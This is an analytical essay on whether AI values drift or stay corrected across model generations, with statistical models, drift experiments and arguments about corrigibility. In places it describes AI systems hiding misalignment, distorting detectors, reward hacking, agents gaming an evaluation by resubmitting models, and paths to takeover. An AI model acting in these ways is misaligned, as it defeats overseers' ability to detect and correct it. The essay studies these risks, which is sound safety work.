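A judge that reads whole answers can at least respond to everything in them, but companies also train models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it. In their October 2026 preprint, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller ask how far the language of that reasoning can move from ordinary human language. They measure the distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another.

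They prove that this distance has no upper limit under verifiable rewards, because a model can keep its answers correct while its reasoning becomes arbitrarily strange. The distance does have an upper limit under supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates complete worked examples. Those examples come from a fixed distribution, and a model that fits them at least as well as before can't be arbitrarily far from human language.

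Both theorems concern the largest possible drift in one training run, so neither shows how much drift usually occurs. The limit for fine-tuning also holds only if the examples stay the same. In a chain of models, each model's predecessor may write the examples, and the target then moves with each generation, as in a random walk. Some examples would have to come from outside the chain to keep all of it near human language.

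Sullivan and Koller compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, using Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and five random seeds for each combination. They measured drift indirectly, by giving other small models part of the reasoning without the question and having them guess the trained model's answer. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after training with verifiable rewards than after fine-tuning. This held when they compared versions with similar accuracy, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

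Qwen showed almost no difference. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 79% under verifiable rewards, but about two thirds of the gain came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn more new things, and the researchers propose that this is when language drifts. They tested only three models on one set of problems, which is weak evidence for such a general claim.

Llama and Gemma models trained with different seeds also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than their fine-tuned counterparts did. Their language had apparently drifted in different directions, which would be expected if the drift were mostly noise rather than a shared bias. If so, legible reasoning would be a neglected dimension in the sense used earlier.

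A third theorem states that any cap on drift also caps the achievable reward. Its measure of drift includes changes in the answers, so it doesn't prove that better answers require less readable reasoning. It also doesn't give the size of the trade-off, and the experiments didn't test it.

### The distance to a laboratory's models

Fresh data anchors the mean because real observations centre on the true mean. Fresh human text records whatever people happen to write, including cruelty and bad advice, so it doesn't centre on the values that developers intend. If 10% of a successor's data is new human text, its values may move a tenth of the way towards those of the text, even where those differ from the intended values. Only judgements or examples that people chose because they express the intended values could serve the same purpose as the 100 fresh observations, and their share of a model's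 training data is probably much smaller than that of new human text as a whole.

In the loops that estimate a mean or a variance, a model influences its successor only through the data it generates. The judged loop also passed on the model's weights, because each round continued to train the same small model. In a laboratory, the older model may supply data and also write the training code, build the tests and grade the answers, but the new model often starts from newly trained weights. Starting fresh could lower the gain a great deal, since nothing carries over through the weights. But if the older model supplies both the examples and the grades, its faults can reach the successor through either one, and the gain could be higher than one would expect from the share of synthetic data.

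The loops also repeat one fixed procedure for a modest number of rounds, with language models of at most 7 billion parameters. Developers, by contrast, change their procedure with every model. They can also test a finished model against the values they intend and discard it if it fails. None of these loops includes that form of correction.

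## Can gain and noise be estimated from a few generations?

Eleven successive models decline 50, 46, 49, 44, 43, 45, 40, 37, 41, 42 and 38 of the 100 borderline requests. The developers want 40, so the deviations are +10, +6, +9, +4, +3, +5, 0, −3, +1, +2 and −2. Something seems to be correcting the initial overcaution, and the developers want to know how strongly.

The usual method is to pair each deviation with the next one, which gives ten pairs, and fit a straight line to them by least squares:

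next deviation = intercept + slope × current deviation

This is the handoff equation with a bias, so the slope estimates the gain a and the intercept estimates b. The scatter of the points around the line estimates the noise, and the intercept divided by one minus the slope estimates the long-run average deviation. Here the noise is 3.1 requests, the slope is 0.55 and the intercept is 0.46, so the models should average about 41 refusals in the long run. Some researchers regress the change in the deviation on the current deviation instead. The slope then estimates a − 1, here −0.45, and its absolute value estimates the correction strength k.

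The series was generated with a gain of 0.8, no bias and errors with a typical size of 3 requests. Ten handoffs gave a good estimate of the noise but a poor one of the gain. The slope has a standard error of 0.26, and its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 1.15, which includes both full correction (a gain of 0) and a random walk (a gain of 1).

Developers who are certain there is no bias can force the line through the anchor. The estimated gain is then 0.61, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.01. But if they are wrong and a bias is holding the chain steady at +10, the gain will appear to be 1.

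### Drift in long conversations

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, applied this method to conversations with language models. Turns differ from generations because the model's weights stay the same and only the text carries over. But the question is similar, since people often expect a model to stray further from its instructions as a conversation gets longer.

In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone. Over eight turns, the user made conflicting requests, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. Some runs included reminders of the original rules at turns 3 and 6. The researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for each word and those of GPT-4.1, their reference model. They regressed the change in divergence on its current level.

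The table converts their slopes into gains. The intervals come from the published fits, on the assumption that each fit used seven pairs of turns. Eight turns give seven pairs, and all six reported rank correlations are possible with seven pairs.

| Model | Reminders | Slope | Gain | 95% interval for the gain | Equilibrium | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.957 | 0.04 | −1.1 to 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.32 |
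| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.250 | −0.25 | −1.4 to 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.89 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | no | −1.049 | −0.05 | −1.3 to 1.2 | 14.8 | −0.75 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | −1.9 to 1.9 | 15.7 | −0.54 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | no | −1.432 | −0.43 | −1.5 to 0.6 | 20.4 | −0.89 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | −4.0 to 1.2 | 17.6 | −0.82 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force that holds drift near an equilibrium, which reminders can lower. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the fitted equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders. However, a process with a gain of −1.44 would swing ever more widely around 17.6 instead of settling there. For the 70B model, the equilibrium rose with reminders. The evidence for reminders is stronger in a second task, where models played customers with fixed goals. Each of the three models tested had 6% to 12% lower average divergence with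 reminders.

The paper also says that the correlations between the level and the next change are below −0.7, but this is true of only four of the six. It treats the correlations as further evidence of a restoring force, but a series with no memory would produce much the same correlation.

### Why −0.7 is what chance would give

Suppose each value is a fresh draw with variance V, unrelated to the one before. A high value will usually be followed by a fall, simply because the next value is likely to be more ordinary. The covariance between the level and the next change is −V, and the change has a variance of 2V, so the correlation is

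−V / sqrt(V × 2V) = −1/√2 = −0.71

The regression slope is −1, and the line explains half of the variation in the changes. Both LLaMA-3.1-70B slopes and the GPT-4.1 slope without reminders are within 0.05 of −1. Without reminders, the line explains 49% of the variation for both models.

Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, discuss the same problem in stroke research, where patients with the worst impairment often improve most. They point out that when the first and second measurements are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the first measurement and the change is −0.71, so a test should compare the observed correlation with that value instead of 0.

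For a settled chain with gain a, the correlation is −sqrt((1 − a)/2). It is −0.5 for a gain of 0.5, −0.32 for 0.8 and −0.22 for 0.9, so a strong negative correlation is evidence against a gain near 1, at least in a long series. The conversation results support the claim that drift stays bounded.

The results don't show that anything reduces accumulated drift. A gain near zero could mean that the model repairs almost all of its earlier drift at each turn, or that drift never carries over because the divergence depends mostly on what the user has just asked for. The second explanation is plausible here, since all the models changed behaviour together at turn 8, when the instructions became impossible to reconcile. If it is right, we can't learn from this experiment what would happen to a deviation that did carry over, as a predecessor's faults may in training.

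Four of the six intervals for the gain also include 1. Dongre and colleagues report that every slope remained negative when they resampled the conversations. Resampling shows how much the results vary between conversations, but it can't make up for having only eight turns.

### Short series make correction look stronger

A coin-flip random walk shows why. It starts at 0, moves up or down by 1 at each of three handoffs, and has a gain of exactly 1. Of the eight equally likely paths, four begin with a step up:

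| Path | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 |

The four paths that begin with a step down mirror those that begin with a step up, so they give the same estimates. The average estimate is therefore 0, which would mean full correction, but the process corrects nothing. The error arises because the regression has to estimate the centre from the series itself, and any short path moves back and forth around its own average.

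The bias shrinks slowly as the series grows. For least squares, it is roughly −(1 + 3a)/n with n handoffs. With a gain of 0.8 and ten handoffs, the average estimate is about 0.46, so the 0.55 in the refusal example was fairly typical. Solving the formula for a would correct the 0.55 to 0.93, but it would also raise the standard error from 0.26 to 0.37.

*A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series* (Krone, Albers and Timmerman, 2015) tested several ways to estimate the gain and found that all performed poorly with ten data points. When the true gain was 0.9, 15.1% of the least-squares estimates were outside the range from −1 to 1. No method had at least an 80% chance of distinguishing any positive gain tested, up to 0.9, from zero.

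Showing that a gain is below 1 is also hard. The Dickey–Fuller test, the best-known test for this, subtracts 1 from the estimated gain and divides by the standard error. Random walks often produce low estimates, so the result has to be below about −3 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about −1.9 in an ordinary regression with ten pairs. In the refusal example, the result is −1.7. With the same standard error, the test would rule out a random walk only if the estimated gain were below about 0.2. *Testing for unit roots based on sample autocovariances* (2020) reports that two other tests also have difficulty telling a gain close to 1 from a gain of 1.

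A rough calculation gives the number of handoffs developers would need to rule out a gain of 1. In a long series, the standard error of the estimated gain is about sqrt((1 − a²)/n), so a typical 95% interval excludes 1 once n exceeds 3.84 × (1 + a)/(1 − a). That is about 35 handoffs for a gain of 0.8, 73 for 0.9 and 760 for 0.99. These figures are too low, especially for gains near 1, because they ignore the bias. Ten data points can't distinguish a gain of 0.99 from a random walk, since the two give nearly the same spread after ten handoffs.

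Much longer series haven't settled similar questions in other fields. *Weak signals, strong debates* (2024) uses a large database of population counts to examine whether animal populations return to an equilibrium, and finds that the answer depends almost entirely on the structure of the statistical model. Economists likewise still disagree about whether shocks to gross domestic product fade or last. The paper argues that ecologists can estimate how strongly growth depends on current population size, which is a more modest goal than showing that a population returns to equilibrium in the long run. For a chain of models, the equivalent would be to estimate the gain over the range of deviations seen so far.

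### Measurement error looks like correction

If a test overstates one model's caution, the next model will probably seem less cautious even if its values are the same. The regression treats this apparent return as correction. With measurement error of typical size r and a settled chain of spread s, a long series gives a slope of

a × s² / (s² + r²)

instead of a. Earlier we saw that a test of 100 randomly drawn requests has an error of about 4.9 percentage points. A chain with a gain of 0.8 and a spread of 5 requests would then appear to have a gain of 0.41, however many generations the developers observed.

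The effect can be even larger for a random walk, in which no errors are corrected. If the noise is 1 request per handoff, values vary so little over ten handoffs that most of the movement in the test scores is measurement error. Even without the bias from a short series, the estimated gain would be close to zero, which would wrongly suggest that each generation corrects nearly all the error it inherits.

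Freckleton, Watkinson and colleagues (2006) warn in *Census error and the detection of density dependence* that counting errors can make ecologists detect population regulation that isn't there. Medical researchers have had the same problem. In many trials of blood pressure drugs, patients with the highest initial readings seemed to benefit most, but *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* notes that the pattern disappeared when researchers used appropriate methods.

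In principle, a long series is enough to remove this error. Random measurement error adds to the variance of the scores but not to the covariance between different generations. That covariance is a s² for models one handoff apart and a² s² for models two apart, so dividing the second by the first gives a. The method fails when the gain is zero, because both covariances are then zero. *Estimability of density dependence in models of time series data* finds that, for certain parameter values, researchers can't separate the gain, the noise and the measurement error in a model of this kind without further assumptions about the errors.

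AI developers have an advantage over ecologists here because they can test a saved model again. Repeated tests show how large r is, and averaging them reduces it. Developers could also use a check from *Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea*, which suggests fitting a model with no regulation and calculating how much measurement error it would need to produce the observed data. If that is far more than the error found in repeated tests, measurement error alone can't explain the apparent correction.

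### Planting a known deviation

Developers could create a deviation deliberately instead of waiting for one. They would fine-tune a copy of a model to decline 20 more requests than the original, then let the original and the altered copy each help to train a successor by the same process. If the two successors differ by 12 requests, the gain is 12/20, or 0.6. Any constant bias affects both successors equally, so it cancels out of the difference.

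With noise of 3 requests and accurate tests, one such pair gives the gain with a standard error of sqrt(2) × 3/20, or 0.21. This is more precise than the estimate from ten generations in the refusal example. Five pairs reduce the standard error to below 0.1. Each pair requires one or two extra training runs, so developers would probably have to use small models.

Researchers should plant deviations of several sizes, because correction may weaken with distance. Stroke researchers face a similar problem when they measure recovery. According to the proportional recovery rule, which Goldsmith and colleagues defend, most patients recover about 70% of the movement they could regain, but a smaller group recovers much less, so an average over both groups would describe neither. Critics point out that patients who reach the top of the scale can make recovery look proportional when it isn't. Goldsmith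 and colleagues suggest comparing how widely scores vary before and after recovery. The same comparison can be made for models before and after a handoff. If the handoff removes a fixed share of each planted deviation, the models move closer together. If it removes a fixed number of refusals from each model, they stay as far apart as before, provided none of them reaches the anchor.

A planted fault may be easier to remove than one that arose naturally, since the short fine-tuning used to plant it might change the model only superficially. The experiment also needs a fixed anchor, which the judged training loops in the previous section lacked.

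### What automated alignment researchers can correct

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) measured how much of an existing fault AI agents can remove. The researchers, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten faults, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and shared the results. They could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

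The score for each test was the share of the gap that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. The table shows their best results.

| Fault | Gap closed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 0.04 |
| Deception | 82% | 0.18 |
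| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 0.21 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 0.33 |
| Social bias | 60% | 0.40 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 0.43 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 0.59 |
| Hallucination | 40% | 0.60 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 0.61 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 0.74 |

The best method also beat the original model on a hidden test for all ten faults. On the seven faults for which 28 human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to outperform the best human idea. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

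The last column resembles a gain because it is the share of a fault that survives correction. But the agents repaired finished models and did not train successors, so nobody measured how much of a predecessor's fault would pass to a new model. The researchers also didn't check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training.

The figures probably overstate the correction as well, because each is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if all the methods were equally good, the highest of 150 noisy scores would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including 26 in which agents tried to exploit this noise by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score.

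The geometric mean also makes the numbers harder to interpret. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gets 43%, although the arithmetic mean is 63%. A perfect test score may not be what the developers intend either. For example, a model that never gives in to users might also ignore valid corrections.

Repairing one fault can also create another. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, though each drop was within the margin of error. In the handoff model, these side effects would count as new errors on other dimensions.

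Another experiment is closer to a handoff because a weaker model corrected a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, which was optimising its score on that same audit. The result is still evidence that an AI system can remove a large part of the faults it can measure in a somewhat more capable model, though it doesn't cover faults that the audit misses.

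### Would weakening correction give a warning?

In a settled chain, the correlation between one generation's deviation and the next's, called the autocorrelation, equals the gain. If correction weakened so that the gain rose from 0.5 to 0.9, successive deviations would resemble each other more and spread over a wider range. Scientists who study ecosystems and the climate call this critical slowing down and look for it as an early sign of an abrupt change.

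A chain of models is too short to estimate gain and noise well. Suppose developers estimate the autocorrelation over ten handoffs, then over the next ten. If the gain stays at 0.5, the second estimate will still exceed the first by 0.3 or more about one time in five, by chance. With 50 handoffs in each period, this happens about one time in 24. Krone and colleagues recommend at least 50 data points per period. At ten generations a year, each period would take five years.

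Better tests can also make correction seem to have weakened when it hasn't changed. In the earlier example, measurement error made a gain of 0.8 look like 0.41. If the developers increased the test from 100 to 2,500 requests, the apparent gain would rise to 0.77.

Autocorrelation can also rise without a change in gain if errors start to repeat. With a gain of a and a correlation of rho between successive errors, the autocorrelation is (a + rho)/(1 + a rho). Suppose developers started using the same flawed grader for several generations, so that rho rose from 0 to 0.5. In a chain with a gain of 0.5, autocorrelation would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. This would wrongly suggest that correction had weakened, but the risk would still have increased, because repeated errors widen the band.

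Correction can also fail with no earlier change in the autocorrelation. In the earlier example, where the pull weakens beyond 5 requests from the anchor, the autocorrelation would look normal until a generation moved past that distance. Developers could detect this weakness by planting deviations of 8 or 10 requests and checking how much of each one a handoff removes.

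## Is there reason to expect the gain to stay below one?

No chain of models is long enough yet to show whether its gain is below 1, so expectations rest mostly on argument. The optimistic arguments start from *corrigibility*, which means that an AI system accepts correction from its developers and helps them carry it out.

### Why a corrigible system might improve its successor

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a corrigible system would want its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even if it didn't yet share them perfectly itself. A system that knows those preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. According to *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a critical post that quotes him at length, Christiano therefore pictured a chain of such systems as walking along the bottom of a ravine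 instead of a balance beam, so that a small step to one side leads back to the bottom.

For this to give a gain below 1, the first system must be corrigible enough to start in the ravine, and it must act on its wish to improve when it designs a successor. It must also know what would count as an improvement. The successor must then inherit the corrigibility, or the correction ends after one handoff.

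Earlier we considered a predecessor that moves its successor a fraction p of the way towards the supposed target but fails to recognise a share r of its own deviation, which gives a gain of 1 − p(1 − r). Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect a high p but much less reason to expect a low r, because a system can know that its overseer wants a better approximation without knowing where the present one is wrong. A system that moves its successor 90% of the way but recognises only a tenth of its own deviation has a gain of 0.91.

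Max Harms reaches a similar conclusion in a strategy called CAST, but relies more on people to correct the AI. The AI's only goal is to empower the people it answers to without manipulating them. This goal gives it no reason to resist being changed, so Harms expects an almost corrigible AI to help its creators modify it and to become fully corrigible over time. Here r depends on which errors the creators can detect with the AI's help.

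The critical post points out that this plan gives the AI an incentive to let its creators make certain mistakes, because they design the next version together and only the creators' wishes keep the AI from "fixing" that version to suit itself. Harms relies on the AI's aversion to manipulation to prevent this. If that aversion is weak, the creators become biased evaluators and the chain settles at a false anchor.

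In an older idea of corrigibility, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designers would build a system that understands it may be flawed and defers to them for that reason. They would have to get this property right at the first attempt, but could then take their time correcting everything else. In the handoff model, the other dimensions would have gains below 1 for as long as corrigibility lasted. Corrigibility itself would have no basin around it, so nothing would restore it if it began to weaken.

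### A basin that also requires competence

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses a future in which people leave strategic decisions, and almost all the work of building and aligning new AI systems, to existing ones. Its "Basin of Good Deference" contains systems that are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors better in all three respects, without causing a catastrophe or building something that does. Good intentions aren't enough, because a system that wanted to help could still build a more capable successor before it knew how to align one.

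The argument assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while pursuing other aims, and anything else that would make tests of behaviour very misleading. The systems must also be good at open-ended work that nobody can check effectively. Making the next handoff go well is work of this kind, so the basin depends on a correction step that is among the hardest to check.

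AI systems have to do all this in time, because a rival's AI or a bioweapon could cause a disaster while they are still improving their successors. Redwood Research calls the extra effort needed to stay in the basin a tax on capability research. It could be negligible or ten times the effort that goes into capabilities. In the handoff model, correction strength then depends on how much of each generation's effort goes into correction, so a race between developers would raise the gain by reducing that share. AI systems could get some more time by negotiating with rivals or sharing alignment methods.

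Redwood Research estimates that if the systems get a good start and have a small or moderate lead over rivals, such as one month, their chance of managing these risks is perhaps above 90%. That figure leaves out the chance of a good start. Redwood is somewhat confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how the basin works, how easily a system could get into it and whether it is real. It recommends deferring to AI systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because people can oversee them more easily. People could also keep making the strategic decisions until later systems were good enough to take over.

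### Why testing might stop helping

The main objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* is that developers can learn only so much from tests. Suppose a shipbuilder can test a new design only on a lake. Leaks and poor handling show up at once and are easy to fix. But the customer wants a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once the ship passes every test on the lake, the builder learns nothing from further tests and has to rely on understanding how the ocean differs.

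For an AI system, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. The post uses human psychology to suggest what might change then that earlier behaviour would not reveal. A person may have a desire that never surfaces because it seems unattainable, or may keep a habit only until they examine the reasons for it. Someone who behaves well by imagining a mentor's approval may eventually learn the mentor's blind spots.

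A corrigible AI would want to report such a flaw, but before the change it would be speculating about its future self, much like the developers. After the change, it may no longer want to report anything. A commenter asked why there couldn't be a period in between, when the AI notices the change and still wants help. The author agreed that there could be, particularly if the change is gradual, but expected many changes to be quick or messy. Another commenter compared the process to losing religious faith, which often happens in stages that a watchful pastor could notice.

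The usual way of fixing faults may make matters worse. Developers can train against each bad behaviour they see until it disappears, without knowing whether they removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. Reading the model's written reasoning is of limited help, according to the post, because a capable model may be able to weigh the consequences of writing a thought before it writes it.

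Defenders of current methods reply that every problem caught still improves the odds, and that better tools for examining a model's internals will catch some problems that its behaviour doesn't reveal. The author accepts this but thinks the benefit levels off early, and calls the iterative path "near guaranteed to fail". The author reached that estimate by imagining design flaws that would pass every test and judging how plausible each one is, but admits that this could overstate the risk, since a more inventive person would think of more flaws. The ship example shows that testing can miss dangerous flaws, but not how many an AI system would have.

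### Misalignment as entropy

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal state the pessimistic view more generally as the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment each time using fixed and unreliable measures. A modification could be a new training run or the growth of an agent's long-term memory.

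Their first argument compares alignment to the heat in a warm pot. Heat concentrated in the pot is a very specific arrangement, which random molecular motion makes less specific. Alignment is also specific, so random changes should tend to destroy it. A burner keeps the pot warm only until the gas runs out, and selection against a fixed measure may likewise stop preserving alignment. A language model trained too long against a fixed reward model, a program that scores its answers, learns to exploit the program's flaws. In one case, the language model filled its answers with high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family".

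Clymer and colleagues then object to their own argument. A misaligned system has to hide its misalignment to escape correction, and covert misalignment is a specific arrangement too. Drift would favour it over alignment only if there were some asymmetry between them. The *counting argument* is that far more sets of goals are compatible with covert misalignment than with alignment, which would create such an asymmetry. As far as they know, nobody has tested this.

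Once a system drifts undetectably, nothing corrects it. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of drifting per step, and developers catch and reset 95% of those that do. Each agent then has a 0.5% chance per step of drifting without being caught, so 39% of all agents will have done so after 100 steps and 92% after 500.

Drift was much slower in the group's first toy model, which simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they drifted and how easily developers could detect the drift. Selection removed the agents that drifted most readily, so the surviving population became steadily more stable. The survivors' expected time before drifting grew in proportion to the number of steps, t, so the risk per step fell roughly as 1/t. Total drift therefore grew logarithmically, and alignment fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. When the initial population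 contained fewer very stable agents, much more misalignment accumulated before the drift slowed. A laboratory choosing among a few candidate models has far less variety to select from than this simulation did.

The second toy model applies gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, to four numbers, including the system's alignment and the bias of a detector that measures it. Each time the detector registers misalignment, training improves the alignment but also biases the detector slightly more toward overstating it. Noise in the training adds to this bias. Eventually the detector registers full alignment while the system is badly misaligned. The drift stopped short of complete misalignment when the researchers added a penalty for distorting the detector. Such a penalty could arise in practice if a lie detector relied on the same internal representations that a model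 needs for its tasks.

They also ran a small experiment with real language models. They fine-tuned the models, then gave them dilemmas in which obeying the law conflicted with self-preservation. In one, a model had to advise on a law requiring off-switches for AI, and could either assess it accurately or mislead the legislators. LLaMA-70B hardly drifted. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't fit the hypothesis either. The researchers couldn't explain the difference between the two models.

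Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language model agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, was not trained to be honest or harmless, yet its written reasoning seems mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they had seen looked like imitation of characters from the training text or behaviour that training had directly rewarded. For more powerful systems, they think the hypothesis will probably be wrong or harmless, but they still consider it a real possibility.

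A commenter on their post suggested that damage to a model's fine-tuning would move its behaviour back towards that of the original pre-trained model. If so, the values would settle at a false anchor instead of wandering.

### Deviations that nobody can detect

The ship and the lenient detector make it hard to believe that every dimension has the same gain. If evaluators can't detect a deviation, they can't correct it deliberately, so its gain is 1 unless it fades for some other reason. Meanwhile, the dimensions they measure look stable.

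Repairs may even feed the hidden part. Suppose that when developers remove some excess caution from a model, a share c of it only moves to requests that nobody tests. With v for the visible deviation, h for the hidden one and a for the gain on the visible part,

v(t+1) = a v(t) + e(t)

h(t+1) = h(t) + c (1 − a) v(t)

Each new error eventually disappears from the tests, but a share c of it stays hidden permanently. The hidden deviation is therefore c times the sum of all past errors, apart from whatever is still visible, and it behaves like a random walk.

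With a gain of 0.8, noise of 3 requests and c at 0.2, the visible spread settles at 5 requests. The hidden spread reaches 3.9 requests after 50 handoffs and 8.3 after 200. Fully correcting the visible deviation at every handoff would slightly increase the hidden spread after 50 handoffs, to 4.2 requests, because it hides the errors sooner. With a constant bias of one request, the visible offset settles at 5 requests, but the hidden offset reaches 9 after 50 handoffs and keeps growing.

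Better evaluators reduce c. If they cut it from 0.2 at the first handoff to 0.2/2 at the second, 0.2/3 at the third and so on, the hidden spread in this example would always stay below 0.8 requests. But the tests would have to keep improving at that pace and reveal problems that earlier repairs had only hidden.

Developers can also run new tests on old models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, recommends saving models together with the tests and working conditions of their time. If each new audit of an old model finds less new misbehaviour, the total found so far should be close to the model's true rate. EleutherAI reports that Claude models tended to score worse when Anthropic re-tested them with newer versions of the Petri audit, which suggests that earlier audits had missed something. But the AI judges had also changed, so stricter grading may explain part of the difference. By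 the time new results arrive, the old model may already have helped to train several successors, so EleutherAI suggests letting older, better-understood systems do the work of AI development.

Hidden changes may also have side effects. A model that distorts a detector might become worse at coding, as in the second toy model. A sudden increase in misbehaviour should show up even if detection is poor, because uncooperative systems need time to develop new ways to evade detection. If detectors catch only a tenth of misbehaviour and the true rate jumps from 5% to 50%, the observed rate jumps from 0.5% to 5%. A gradual change gives much less warning, and the handoff model predicts gradual change when the noise is small.

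### A model of uncooperative labour

EleutherAI built a quantitative model of whether oversight can keep up. It tracks the share of the AI labour building new AI that is uncooperative, rather than a distance from intended values. Work counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it and it tends to make successors behave the same way. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so the speed of AI progress affects when the uncooperative share changes but not the path it follows.

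Uncooperative work comes from two sources. Cooperative systems produce some by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and existing uncooperative work reproduces itself. Fixes intercept part of both. If q is the uncooperative share, l the leakage rate and f the share that fixes intercept, then once human labour is negligible the uncooperative share of new work is

(1 − f) [l (1 − q) + q] / F

where F is slightly below 1 because some interceptions discard the work. This version assumes that both kinds of labour reproduce equally well, as in the central case.

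In the central case, leakage is 6.2% and the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, where f is about 19%. The expression in square brackets is then 0.0465 + 0.25 = 0.2965, and fixes reduce this to 0.24. Dividing by an F of 0.96 gives 0.25 again, so the share stops changing. This is another case of the offset formula b/(1 − a), with leakage as the bias. Here the gain a is 0.79 for each full replacement of the labour pool, and the bias b is 0.052.

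The share starts at only 5% because the calibration assumes five units of human labour for every unit of AI labour. Existing uncooperative AI work therefore produces only about 12% of new uncooperative work today, but 84% at the plateau. The uncooperative pool also becomes harder to detect as it grows, which lowers f from 28% to 19%. If f had stayed at 28%, the share would have settled at about 16%.

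EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high-risk, and relatively modest changes to the central case bring it below that line.

| Change from the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | about 25% |
| Leakage from AI work about half as large | under 10% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces over 30% less effectively | under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | under 10% |
| Known problems fixed six times as fast | under 10% |
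| Known problems fixed almost at once | about 8% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | about 1.5% |
| Known problems fixed more slowly | can rise to full takeover |

Faster repairs alone have a limited effect because developers can only fix what they have observed. Changing the initial share or the leakage from human work doesn't affect the long-run result.

When EleutherAI sampled the uncertain parameters, 35% of the simulated futures stayed below 10% in the long run. If the rate of detected misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour first equals human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises to 60%. Otherwise it falls to 29%. But for every good path in the sample, there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's, so a clean record doesn't prove that a path is safe. Letting leakage and reproduction rates fluctuate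 reduced the share of good outcomes to between 20% and 29%. A few bad periods can do harm that good periods don't undo, much as occasional gains above 1 widened the tail in the handoff model.

The 25% figure depends on uncertain assumptions. EleutherAI considers the model valid only while there is much more cooperative than uncooperative labour, so the result is better read as "well above 10%" than as a forecast. The initial 5% comes from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% and a rough guess that current monitoring covers half of the problem. The model also treats all present misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although EleutherAI says this isn't true today. If it remains untrue, the uncooperative share stays small.

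### Oversight as maintenance

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes alignment as a number between 0 and 1 that people have to maintain. With A for alignment, H for the human effort spent on oversight and D for the pressure to drift,

dA/dt = (1 − A) H − A D

Oversight closes a fraction of the remaining gap to perfect alignment, while drift destroys a fraction of the alignment that exists. The two balance at

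A* = H / (H + D)

Alignment settles at 0.56 when H = 0.5 and D = 0.4, and at 0.2 if H falls to 0.1. Without oversight, alignment decays exponentially to zero.

Alignment approaches its steady level at a rate of H + D. Stronger drift makes it settle sooner but at a lower level, so settling quickly is not evidence of good correction. For example, if D rises from 0.4 to 1.6 while H stays at 0.5, the relaxation time falls from 1.1 to 0.5 units of time and the steady level falls from 0.56 to 0.24.

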